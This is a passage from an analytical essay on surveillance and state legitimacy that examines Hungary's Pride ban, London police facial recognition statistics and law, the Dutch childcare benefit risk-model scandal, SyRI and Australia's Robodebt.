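The effect of facial recognition is much harder to determine. One law introduced the ban, the fines and the recognition power on the same day, so no group of Hungarians faced the ban without the cameras. Anger at surveillance may have brought some people out, and fear of identification may have kept others at home. Both effects are compatible with a record crowd, since even more people might have come if the police had been unable to identify them. LGBT people who had not come out to their families or employers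 had the most to lose from being identified, and supporters with less to fear may have taken their places.

The marchers also had some protection. Because the mayor was hosting the event, they could tell themselves it was lawful, and people who anticipated a huge crowd could expect the police to overlook them. The organiser in Pécs had no such protection. Comparing turnout in the two cities might show how much the mayor's support mattered, but it would not isolate the effect of the cameras either, since the same law applied in both.

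The ban was unpopular from the start. Népszava's *Medián* (2026) reports that a Medián poll in spring 2025 found only 27 per cent of Hungarians in favour of banning Pride marches. The poll found that 21 per cent supported Pride, 28 per cent thought its aims important but the event too provocative, and 22 per cent disagreed with its aims but would not have banned it. In Beetham's terms, the ban had a legitimacy deficit, even among many people who disliked Pride.

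In a second Medián poll, taken just after the 2026 election for Háttér, an LGBT rights organisation, 69 per cent agreed that people should be able to hold marches for LGBT rights. A year earlier, 71 per cent had opposed a ban or at least not wanted one. The questions differed, but the similar figures give no sign that the dispute changed many minds about the right to march. Neither poll seems to have included a question about facial recognition. Hungarians may well dislike surveillance of protesters, as many of Karpa and Rochlitz's respondents did, but this is a guess and doesn't show that surveillance affected how they voted.

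The link to the election is weaker still. According to PISM, Tisza campaigned on corruption, failing public services, economic stagnation and rising prices, and promised to recover EU money that Brussels had frozen. *Orbán’s out, Magyar’s in* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, also cites leaked recordings of Orbán and his foreign minister talking to Russian officials, and whistleblowers' accounts of a secret service operation against Tisza. It also credits Magyar, who spent a year visiting towns and villages that had been Fidesz strongholds. Neither analysis mentions Pride or facial recognition.

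The size of the defeat makes the Pride law an unlikely main cause. Tisza led by 14.6 percentage points, so for the law to explain the gap, about 7.3 per cent of voters would have had to switch from Fidesz to Tisza because of it. CEPS puts Tisza's vote at over three million, which implies more than 400,000 switchers. That is more than the organisers' highest estimate of the crowd, and many of the marchers surely opposed Orbán already. Most Fidesz supporters also did not object to the ban, since only 29 per cent of them accepted LGBT marches in the 2026 poll. However, that poll cannot show whether the ban had driven others away, because anyone who left Fidesz over it would no longer have counted as a Fidesz supporter.

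The march could still have mattered indirectly. Spike reports that many saw it as a major blow to Orbán's prestige, and it may have emboldened hidden opponents in the way Kuran described. CEPS describes Magyar urging voters to "fear no more", a message that would have been easier to believe after 100,000 people had ignored a ban without paying a fine. But Hungarians could already learn from polls that many others disliked the government, so they needed such encouragement less than Czechoslovaks did in 1989. Testing this would require polls that followed the same voters from before the march to the election.

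Orbán's defeat also does not mean that Hungarians had rejected the state's right to rule. A record share of them voted, Orbán conceded, and the new government took over the same police and the same register of faces. Voters removed a government through rules that both sides accepted, which is a sign of procedural legitimacy, although CEPS mentions documented attempts to buy and coerce votes in poor rural areas.

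## Live facial recognition by police in London

The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, uses live facial recognition mostly at crime hotspots, to look for people it already has a reason to find. It announces its deployments beforehand and publishes the results of each one, so outsiders can check far more than they can in Moscow or Budapest. But Parliament has never passed a law specifically about the technology. The police have relied on general powers and their own policies, and the government did not say it would legislate until November 2026.

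### One deployment in Brixton

The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every live facial recognition deployment from 6 January to 16 October. It shows that on 14 May the Met ran its cameras on Brixton Road in south London for 7 hours and 20 minutes.

Officers compile a watchlist no more than 24 hours before each deployment. It includes people wanted by the courts or the police, and people under court-imposed conditions, such as registered sex offenders and stalkers. The Brixton list had 17,585 people on it. The Met also publicises the date, time and place, puts up signs and sends uniformed officers. Both people who object to the cameras and people on the watchlist can therefore avoid them by taking another street.

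The cameras, usually on a van, film everyone who walks through a small area. Software compares each face with every face on the watchlist and scores how similar they are. If a score reaches a threshold, which was 0.64 throughout 2026, the system sends officers an alert. The score measures similarity, so 0.64 does not mean a 64 per cent chance that both pictures show the same person.

The threshold has to be strict because the software makes so many comparisons. The Brixton cameras scanned about 39,729 faces, and checking each against the 17,585 on the watchlist makes nearly 700 million comparisons. If the software had wrongly matched one pair of faces in a million, it would have produced about 700 false alerts. It produced 25 alerts, and the Met recorded all of them as correct.

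After an alert, an officer compares the two pictures, decides whether to approach the person and tries to find out who they are. According to a study in the journal *Data & Policy*, cited by the local news site SW Londoner, even a correct match is not enough for reasonable suspicion under British law. In Brixton, officers made 15 arrests, dealt with two alerts in some other way and took no action on eight. The system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match, and the police delete the watchlist after the deployment.

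### Two error rates

The Met's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025 gives totals for a full year. It does not cover 2026, but the figures for each deployment up to 16 October add up as follows:

| | September 2024 to September 2025 | 6 January to 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 | 295 |
| Faces seen | 3,147,436 | About 4.65 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 2,878 |
| Confirmed false alerts | 10 | 17 |
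| Arrests | 962 | 1,496 |
| False alerts as a share of faces | 0.0003 per cent | 0.0004 per cent |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 0.5 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| Faces seen for each arrest | About 3,270 | About 3,110 |

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* gives a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent, based on 10 false alerts from 3,147,436 faces. This rate is useful to someone who wants to know the risk of walking past a camera. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong, which was 10 times out of 2,077, or about 0.5 per cent. That is about 1,500 times the first rate, but still very low. SW Londoner calculates that 87.5 per cent of alerts were false in 2020.

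The low error rate matters because so few people in a crowd are wanted. Wrongly flagging even 1 per cent of faces would have made nearly all the alerts false. Matching a face is much easier than predicting dissent, because an officer can usually check a match within minutes.

The Met's figures could somewhat understate the true error rate. The 2026 list has about 50 alerts that the Met counts as true but "unconfirmed", presumably because officers never established who the person was. If all of them were wrong, just over 2 per cent of alerts were false. The figures also can't measure how many people on the watchlist walked past without triggering an alert. They count faces rather than people, so a commuter who passes the cameras five times is counted five times. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, was therefore probably wrong to say that police had scanned over three million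 people in a year.

The group was right, however, that most people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. In the year to September 2025, about 54 per cent of alerts did not lead to an arrest. Some of these alerts concerned people the police only wanted to check. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, officers used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaking their conditions. Earlier, in Lewisham, officers stopped a sex offender whom a court had forbidden to hide his internet history, and found that he had a private browsing app. He went to prison for 20 months. Many people would approve of such checks, but they differ from catching fugitives because they use the cameras to supervise people who may be obeying the law.

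Whether one arrest for every 3,270 faces is a good result depends on whom the police arrest and whether they would have found them anyway. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) lists 549 arrests of people wanted by the courts, 347 of people wanted by the Met and 85 for breaches of conditions. These add up to more than the total of 962, so some people must be in two groups. The Met says more than a quarter of those arrested were involved in violence against women and girls. Ordinary policing had evidently not found one man who had been wanted for nearly ten years.

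Accurate software does not guarantee arrests. Police responsible for London's railways ran a trial that cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. It produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition, Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. At the Met's rate, scanning that many faces would have led to about 150 arrests. The trial's software flagged the wrong person about as rarely as the Met's, so the difference in arrests was probably due to the watchlists, the locations or the officers' response.

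### Eight of ten false alerts

Eight of the ten people the system falsely flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant.

Ten cases are few, but they are enough to test whether chance is a good explanation. Suppose that each false alert was equally likely to fall on anyone who walked past, and that a share *p* of those people were Black. The chance that at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people is then

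P = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

| Share of passers-by who are Black | Chance of eight or more in ten |
|---|---|
| 13.5 per cent (London's population in the 2021 census) | About 4 in a million |
| 25 per cent | About 1 in 2,400 |
| 50 per cent | About 1 in 18 |

The Met's reply is therefore plausible only if about half the people who walked past the cameras were Black. SW Londoner found that almost half of the 2025 deployments were in wards where the Black share of the population was above the London average of 13.5 per cent. The share of Black passers-by was therefore higher than that average, but probably far below half. The Met may have meant a different comparison, but the imbalance relative to London's population is very unlikely to be due to chance.

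False alerts could fall mostly on Black Londoners even if the software recognises all faces equally well. A false alert occurs when a passer-by looks like someone on the watchlist, so if many of the people on the list are Black, a Black passer-by is more likely to resemble one of them. Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch similarly told SW Londoner that the watchlist disproportionately targets ethnic minorities. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software independently and found it accurate and balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the Met uses.

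The Met could help settle this by publishing the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and of the people it falsely flags. Adding the 17 false alerts from 2026 would nearly triple the sample, but the list of deployments does not include ethnicity.

The harm was small in most of these cases. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The Met says that no false alert from live facial recognition has ever led to an arrest. But Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras wrongly identified near London Bridge in February 2024, told the BBC that the stop had been "intimidating" and "aggressive". If Tyler is right about procedural justice, the way officers behave during a stop affects the Met's legitimacy more than the software's error rate does.

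### The Croydon pilot

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to lamp posts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street in Croydon, south London. Officers monitored the footage remotely and switched the cameras on only when colleagues were on the street. Over 24 operations, more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras and police made 173 arrests, with one false alert. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* also reports that crime in the area was 10.5 per cent lower than in the same months a year earlier, and that offences of violence against women and girls were down by 21 per cent.

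The arrests are well documented, but the fall in crime is weak evidence that the cameras reduced it. Comparing the same months accounts only for seasonal changes. Crime may have been falling in other town centres too, and the announcement gives no figures for a similar place without the cameras. The Met chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and places with unusually high crime in one year tend to have less the next year whatever the police do (regression to the mean).

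The Met had other reasons for choosing Croydon, including the success of its earlier deployments there. If some of those took place in the winter of 2024–25, the comparison is between more and less facial recognition, not between facial recognition and none. The operations also brought specialist and neighbourhood officers to the high street, who could have deterred crime even with the cameras off.

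One arrest every 35 minutes implies that the cameras ran for only about 100 hours, or 2 per cent of the six months. They could still have had a larger effect than this suggests if the people arrested would otherwise have committed many more offences locally. The Met says 61 per cent of the offences linked to the arrests took place in Croydon, which makes this more plausible. Offenders may also have stayed away from the high street even when the cameras were off, but some probably then offended elsewhere.

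A better test would be to install the cameras earlier in some randomly chosen town centres than in others, and compare how crime changed in each group. Xu's research on street cameras in China made a similar comparison, but without random selection. Until someone makes such a comparison in London, the 10.5 per cent figure should not count as an effect of facial recognition. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, nevertheless cited the figure when it announced the new law in November 2026.

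### What the courts decided

In the leading British case, the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges took South Wales Police to court after its cameras scanned crowds in Cardiff while he was shopping and again while he was at a protest. The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2020. According to the Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025), the court ruled that the police had a legal basis for using facial recognition, consisting of a patchwork of common law powers, legislation, codes of practice and police guidance.

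But the Court of Appeal also held that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras. The force had also not properly assessed the effect on privacy or taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. When the Met and the government mention only the legal basis, they omit these limits on police use of the technology.

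In 2026 the Met won a judicial review, a court's examination of whether a public body has acted lawfully, brought by Thompson and Big Brother Watch over its use of live facial recognition. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the court found that the Met's policy complied with human rights law and contained clear, precise and effective safeguards. The ruling is consistent with *Bridges*, because a force that writes down who can be on its watchlists and where it can use them has addressed the main defect that the Court of Appeal found in South Wales.

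The court decided only whether the Met's policy was lawful, and Parliament may still consider a lawful policy unwise and want to change it. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, therefore went too far when he said after the ruling that the question was no longer whether to use facial recognition but why the police would choose not to.

The deployment figures also suggest that the police look for much the same people almost everywhere they deploy, although the Met says that each watchlist is "bespoke" and "intelligence-led". On 6 January 2026, the list in Ilford, in east London, had 16,843 people on it, and the one in Harrow, on the other side of the city, had 16,834. The lists also grew gradually over the year, to about 18,500 in October. Lists so similar in size are probably nearly identical. This may be sensible, since wanted people travel.

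### A law after the fact

The government consulted on a new law from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. According to the options assessment, the rules are complex and difficult to understand, which limits public confidence and may also leave the police without enough confidence to use the technology at greater scale. The law is therefore meant to allow more facial recognition as well as to regulate it.

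Civil liberties groups also wanted a law, but for different reasons. In its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), Big Brother Watch objects that facial recognition has spread across police forces and private companies without any specific legislation. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter in June 2026 setting out what they considered the minimum necessary human rights protections.

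The Met used live facial recognition cameras almost twice as often in 2026 as in the year to September 2025. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) describes a plan to put static cameras in Soho and the rest of the West End by the end of the year. Big Brother Watch urged the Met to stop until Parliament had legislated. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports that Rowley replied to such criticism by saying policing would fail if it could not use technology to keep pace with criminals.

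On 4 November 2026 the government announced plans for a statute that would give the police and other public bodies specific powers and obligations, as set out in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). A new independent body would take over the work of existing regulators, monitor compliance and enforce standards. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), someone independent of the police would have to test the technology for bias by age, gender and race. In extreme cases, the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using it.

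The statute would also allow facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people could be in an area. With some 18,000 people on the watchlist, officers could truthfully say this about almost any busy street in London. The law would not restrict the police much unless it specified who can be on the list and how likely they must be to turn up.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but found it short of detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, which safeguards will be in the statute and which in a code of practice, and whether the new body will have enough money. These are the right questions, because a watchdog without staff or powers would be one of the symbolic safeguards that Sania and colleagues described. The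 answers should come with the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet introduced when Webster wrote on 17 November.

The government also wants Parliament to be able to add other technologies later. The consultation covered software that draws conclusions from behaviour, for example by detecting someone pacing at a suicide hotspot. It also asked whether the police should be able to search other government databases for faces they can't find in their own records. Hungary's police can already do this with identity card photographs. Allowing it in Britain would be the kind of function creep Königs warned about.

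### Accuracy and the watchlist

Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch said that live facial recognition "treats millions of innocent people like suspects" and could make London feel like an open prison. This is the critics' main complaint, and better software would not resolve it. The Met replies that it tells people where the cameras are, deletes the data of everyone who doesn't match and leaves every decision to a trained officer. Rowley said the safeguards protect freedom of expression as well as privacy.

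The police's argument is stronger as a description of current practice. A person who walks past a camera in Brixton loses very little, and a system that deletes face data within moments is very different from one that records everyone's movements. But the critics are right that these limits depend on the police following their own policy. The equipment would identify protesters just as well as burglars if someone changed the watchlist, which takes less than a day. The authorities in Moscow made this kind of change, using cameras first to fight crime, then to catch protesters and later conscripts. A statute could not rule this out, since a later parliament could amend it, but the amendment would at least require a public vote in Parliament.

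### Where public support comes from

The Home Office surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,920 adults in England and Wales, and two in three supported police use of facial recognition. They thought it would help to catch criminals, make the public safer and find missing or vulnerable people. They also worried about misuse, hacking, false identification and the privacy of their data.

Support seems to be higher in London. In a survey for the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime in early 2025, four in five people supported live facial recognition. The Met also says that 85 per cent of Londoners back it to "keep them safe", but that figure refers to particular uses, such as finding serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people who are a risk to themselves. Neither figure covers a watchlist of demonstrators, which Londoners might well support less, judging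 by Karpa and Rochlitz's experiment.

Majorities in every borough and demographic group supported the cameras, according to the Met's report. But small groups can be hard to reach with surveys, so the Home Office also held a public dialogue with under-represented groups. The Home Office concluded from the whole exercise that the public supported a specific law for these technologies. People can want both the cameras and stricter rules for them. The written consultation is weaker evidence of public opinion. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that it drew 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, which the Home Office did not treat as representative.

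The Met also says that facial recognition is helping to build trust in the force, which 74 per cent of Londoners trust. If this were true, the cameras would be adding to the police's performance legitimacy. But the Met offers no comparison between people who have and haven't encountered the cameras, or between areas with many and few deployments, so other causes of a change in trust can't be ruled out.

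Research on Londoners suggests that trust in the police mostly influences support for live facial recognition, rather than the reverse. *Live Facial Recognition: Trust and Legitimacy as Predictors of Public Support for Police Use of New Technology* (Bradford et al., 2020) found that people who trusted the police and thought them legitimate were more likely to accept the technology. A survey at one point in time cannot prove which came first, and something else, such as a general respect for authority, might explain both. But the Met had used the cameras only in a small number of trials by then, and most alerts were false, so few respondents could have come to trust the police because the cameras worked.

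In China, cameras made people feel safer only in cities where residents trusted the local authorities, which also suggests that trust comes before support for the cameras. If so, the Met can use facial recognition with little opposition as long as Londoners trust the police for other reasons, and a scandal unrelated to the cameras could reduce support for them. Researchers could test this with the static cameras in the West End and Soho by surveying the same people before and after the cameras arrive, there and in similar areas without them, to see whether trust in the police changes.

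## Automated fraud detection in Dutch childcare benefits

A flag on a Dutch childcare benefit claim could lead to years of debt, while a false alert from the Metropolitan Police's cameras usually delays someone by a few minutes. Dutch tax officials treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than they owed, and the government resigned over it in 2021. The officials monitored claims without cameras, by checking what parents had declared against documents and official records. Most governments monitor people who claim benefits this way.

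The Netherlands introduced childcare benefit, which covers part of parents' childcare costs, in 2005. The tax authority's benefits department pays it in advance, based on how much parents expect to earn and how much care they expect to use. The department later works out the exact amount and reclaims any excess. A parent who gets a pay rise during the year can therefore owe money without having done anything wrong.

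### How the model scored claims

From April 2013 to November 2019 the department used a "risk classification model" to choose which childcare and rent benefit claims to check. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a November letter to parliament, describes how it worked. Every month, before payments went out, the software gave each claim a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained errors. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2. Staff then checked as many of the highest-scoring new or changed claims as they had time for. The threshold therefore depended on staff capacity, so a claim that went unchecked in a busy month might have been checked in a quiet one.

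Staff trained the model on thousands of earlier claims that officials had found to be correct or incorrect. The model gave more weight to traits that distinguished correct claims from incorrect ones well. These included income, existing benefit debts, whether the parent had a partner, the number of children, the type of childcare and its distance from home. The weights changed as staff added new examples, and traits could strengthen or weaken each other's effects, so the ministry could not say afterwards how much any single trait had added to a score.

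One of the traits was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. Those without it got a higher score, and those with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The department included this trait partly because of a recent benefit fraud involving Bulgarians, and partly because staff believed that foreigners made more mistakes on their forms. It removed the trait from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. But Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022) acknowledges that another trait, the age of a person's citizen service number, was linked to nationality because it indicated how long someone had lived in the country. Removing the nationality trait was therefore not enough to remove nationality's influence.

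Between 2014 and 2019, officials checked about 79,000 people the model had selected. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among them.

A deeper problem was that officials' decisions on flagged claims became new training examples, and officials could reject a whole claim because of one missing document. The model was therefore partly learning which families would break a strict rule, and these were not necessarily the families who cheated. The department added some randomly chosen claims, which made the sample more representative, but officials judged those by the same rule. Officials reduced or stopped 60 to 70 per cent of the claims the model selected, but this is weak evidence that the model was finding fraud, because they applied the same strict rule and an honest claim could contain an error.

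### From a flag to a debt

When the model flagged a new claim, the first payment was late, sometimes by several months. Parents who had reported a change kept their old benefit but had to wait for any increase. An official checked the claim and could ask for documents such as contracts and proof of payment. The official did not know the score or the reason for the check. The department could stop the benefit if parents did not send the documents or if it lost them.

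Until October 2019 the department followed an "all-or-nothing" rule, under which it treated a whole claim as unjustified if parents had failed to pay even a small part of their own share of the costs (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, letter to parliament, 8 December 2021).

Suppose that a year of childcare costs €12,000, of which the state pays €10,000 and the parents should pay €2,000, but they can prove that they paid only €1,800. A proportional rule would reduce the benefit in line with the costs they can prove:

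€10,000 × (11,800 / 12,000) = €9,833

They would have to repay about €167. Under the all-or-nothing rule they had to repay €10,000, which is 60 times as much.

Parents who could not repay at once could ask for a personal payment plan, but the department refused one to anybody it had labelled guilty of "intent or gross negligence". It often applied this label with little evidence or just because the debt was large. Forced collection could then leave a family with less than the legal minimum to live on. In some cases the tax authority also refused to take part in settling the family's other debts. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes parents who lost their jobs and homes, and marriages that broke up under the strain. When parents asked what they had done wrong or which document was missing, officials often did not answer.

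### What the software did and what officials did

As the ministry has stressed, an official, not the model, always decided whether anyone was entitled to benefit. However, the model's flag delayed payment before any official had looked at the claim. Officials did not know the score, which kept a high score from prejudicing their decisions but also meant that they could not tell parents why the department was checking them.

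The department later tested whether officials had been harsher towards people the model selected. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) compared samples of their claims with claims that officials had checked for other reasons, such as an unusually large benefit, and found no sign of harsher treatment. Among childcare claimants who had not fully answered a request for documents, officials sent a reminder to 71 of the 221 the model had selected and 14 of the 197 in the other group. Two outside professors validated the study, but the department's own staff examined the files and checked only procedure, not whether the decisions were right. The result also does little to vindicate the department, because it means that officials treated both groups about equally badly.

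Most victims seem to have got into trouble without being selected by the model. It selected more than 80,000 people, and by January 2024 the state had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims. That is about an eighth of the parents recognised by the end of 2025, although the true share may be somewhat higher because assessments were still going on in 2024.

Many of the other victims had used childcare agencies that the tax authority suspected of helping parents to cheat. Special teams investigated the agencies, and the authority then stopped benefits for whole groups of their customers. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, gives figures for comparing these investigations with the model. An odds ratio of 5 means the odds of selection were five times as high for people of foreign descent as for everyone else.

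| Method | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Check on unusually large benefits | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Investigations of childcare agencies | 16.10 | Not available |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Fraud blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

The model was more skewed toward people of foreign descent than a simple check on large benefits, but much less skewed than the investigations officials ran themselves. Some of the difference may come from low income and other traits more common among people of foreign descent. In any case, replacing the software with officials' judgement would not have made selection fair.

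The software and the investigations were also partly linked. The ministry told parliament in December 2021 that the investigators had not used the model, but admitted four months later that the department had added the model's scores to the investigators' files. The department had also used the scores to choose addresses for joint inspections and in work on terrorist financing. This was function creep, although an outside review in 2023 found that it had not directly led to anyone losing benefits.

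If the rule had been proportional, most flags would have led to some paperwork and a small correction. If the department had kept the all-or-nothing rule but chosen claims by lottery, it would still have ruined families, though different ones. The law and the way officials applied it therefore explain most of the financial damage, while the model helps explain who suffered it. Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, which seems right. Singling people out by nationality was also wrong in itself, even when the check found nothing.

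### The inquiry and the resignation

A parliamentary committee, the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020. Its report of 17 December, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed all three branches of government. Parliament and the cabinet had passed a law without a hardship clause that would have let officials make exceptions. The finance ministry had dealt with parents in bulk rather than case by case. The administrative courts had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, although the law did not require it, and abandoned it only in October 2019.

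The Council of State, which advises on bills, had recommended a hardship clause in 2004. The cabinet refused because the department paid so many benefits that it had to work like a machine, and exceptions would get in the way. The cabinet had therefore decided on machine-like treatment nine years before the department had the model. In August 2013 an official at the social affairs ministry warned that full repayment was a severe punishment for parents who had not known they were doing anything wrong. The committee's remit did not include risk profiles that used nationality, so its report's lack of findings about the model is not evidence that the model was harmless.

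Beetham's test of legality fits this case poorly, because the department had court rulings in its favour for most of the period. His second test, whether shared beliefs justify a rule, fits better. Hardly anyone in the Netherlands would have defended taking €10,000 from a family over €200, so the rule had a legitimacy deficit long before the public knew about it.

Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Two months later, his party again won the most seats in a general election, and he led the next government.

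The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its discriminatory use of nationality, and €3.7 million in April 2022 for the fraud blacklist, as Holla's *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023) records. The blacklist had held data on at least 244,273 people, some of it wrong. Because the fines moved money from one part of the state to another, they mattered mainly as official findings that the state had broken the law.

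### Paying the parents back

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. Parents can claim more if their losses were greater.

The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, and the government expected a total of up to €11.6 billion (answers to parliament in *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). Courts had ordered the compensation agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it had missed the deadline 14,083 times. The government wants to finish by the end of 2027. But Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that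 the foundation handling many of the claims for extra damages completes about 300 a month and would need to reach at least 675.

The state may also have compensated many people it never harmed. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received €30,000 or more, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If they are right, nearly half of the parents recognised as victims should not have been. Senior officials and politicians reportedly ignored internal warnings about this. The ministry is not asking for the money back. After years of demanding perfect paperwork, the state had good reason to give parents the benefit of the doubt, but such a low standard of proof also delayed help for those who had suffered.

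*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions from 3 December, refers to a ruling that makes the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. If other children bring similar cases, the state's bill could grow and compensation may take longer than planned.

### The ruling against SyRI

While the childcare scandal was unfolding, a Dutch court stopped SyRI (System Risk Indication), another system for finding welfare fraud. A 2014 law let public bodies use it to combine their records on work, benefits, taxes, housing, debts and much else. Software compared the combined records with a risk model, and an official analysed the matches and reported people who seemed worth investigating. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two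 writers sued.

On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that welfare fraud was a serious problem and that the state could use new technology against it. But they found that the law did not strike a fair balance between the benefit of fighting fraud and the intrusion into people's lives.

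SyRI failed in court mainly because it was secret. The government would not disclose the risk model or the traits it used, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked. The law did not require officials to tell people that the system had processed their data. The judges were also concerned that a system aimed at poor districts might discriminate, and they could not rule this out because the model was secret.

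The court did not find that SyRI had flagged the wrong people, and it did not forbid the state to link databases. A more transparent system might therefore satisfy a court, much as the Met's written policy did in London. The government did not appeal. In 2024 parliament passed a law, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI", on data sharing between public bodies and some private ones.

The childcare model shared SyRI's main defect, because parents could not find out why it had selected them. The department had stopped using the model three months before the ruling because it needed the staff to deal with complaints and objections. It abolished the model in July 2020 for failing to meet data protection rules.

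### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, caused similar harm with much simpler software. Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures. The scheme divided each person's annual income by the number of fortnights in a year:

assumed fortnightly income = annual income / 26

Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would have an annual income of A$26,000. The scheme counted this as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which the person had truthfully reported earning nothing. It then required repayment unless the person could disprove the figure, often with payslips from years earlier.

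An average could not prove what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight, so the debts had no legal basis. The government conceded this in a court case in November 2019. By then it had claimed about A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people and collected around A$750 million. It agreed to refund that money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

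In the Netherlands, software selected claims for review and officials created the debts. In Australia, an automated calculation created the debts, mostly without an official checking it. Officials who checked payslips would have caught many of Australia's mistakes. But Dutch officials reviewed every claim the model selected, and the rule they were applying was unjust. The Dutch case therefore casts doubt on the usual remedy of keeping a human in the loop.

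### New rules for algorithms

The most important Dutch reforms changed the benefit rules and had little to do with software. The courts ended the all-or-nothing rule in 2019, and parliament added a hardship clause in 2020. The current government is also exploring whether it could award benefits automatically and make each award final, so that families would not have to repay advances. This would require the state to use more of the data it holds, with the aim of paying people correctly rather than looking for suspects.

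The government commissioned a human rights assessment, a set of questions for officials to work through before they adopt an algorithm, and in 2022 parliament called for such assessments to be compulsory for systems that evaluate people. In December 2022 the government also opened a public register where agencies describe the algorithms they use. Registration was not legally required at first, and Privacy-Web's *Amnesty overheid doet te weinig tegen etnisch profileren door algoritmes* reports that Amnesty wants it to be compulsory for risk profiling. A register is useful to journalists and researchers, but it describes a system in general terms, so a parent cannot use it to find out why an official is checking their claim.

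The reforms did not quickly end discriminatory profiling. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) examines an algorithm that the student finance agency used to look for grant fraud and that discriminated against students with a migration background. The agency stopped using it only in 2023, two years after the cabinet resigned.

In August 2025 the data protection authority asked the tax authority for a plan to test its selection tools against the EU's rules on automated decisions (Ministerie van Financiën, *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie*, 2025). One of the data protection authority's conditions is that a flag should have no serious consequences until a person has properly reviewed it. The childcare model would not have met this condition because it delayed payments. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt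 to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

### Did the scandal reduce trust?

The evidence on trust shows only a national trend. In surveys by Statistics Netherlands, the share of people who trusted the lower house of parliament rose to just over half in 2020, fell to about a quarter in 2022, and was still far below its 2020 level in 2024.

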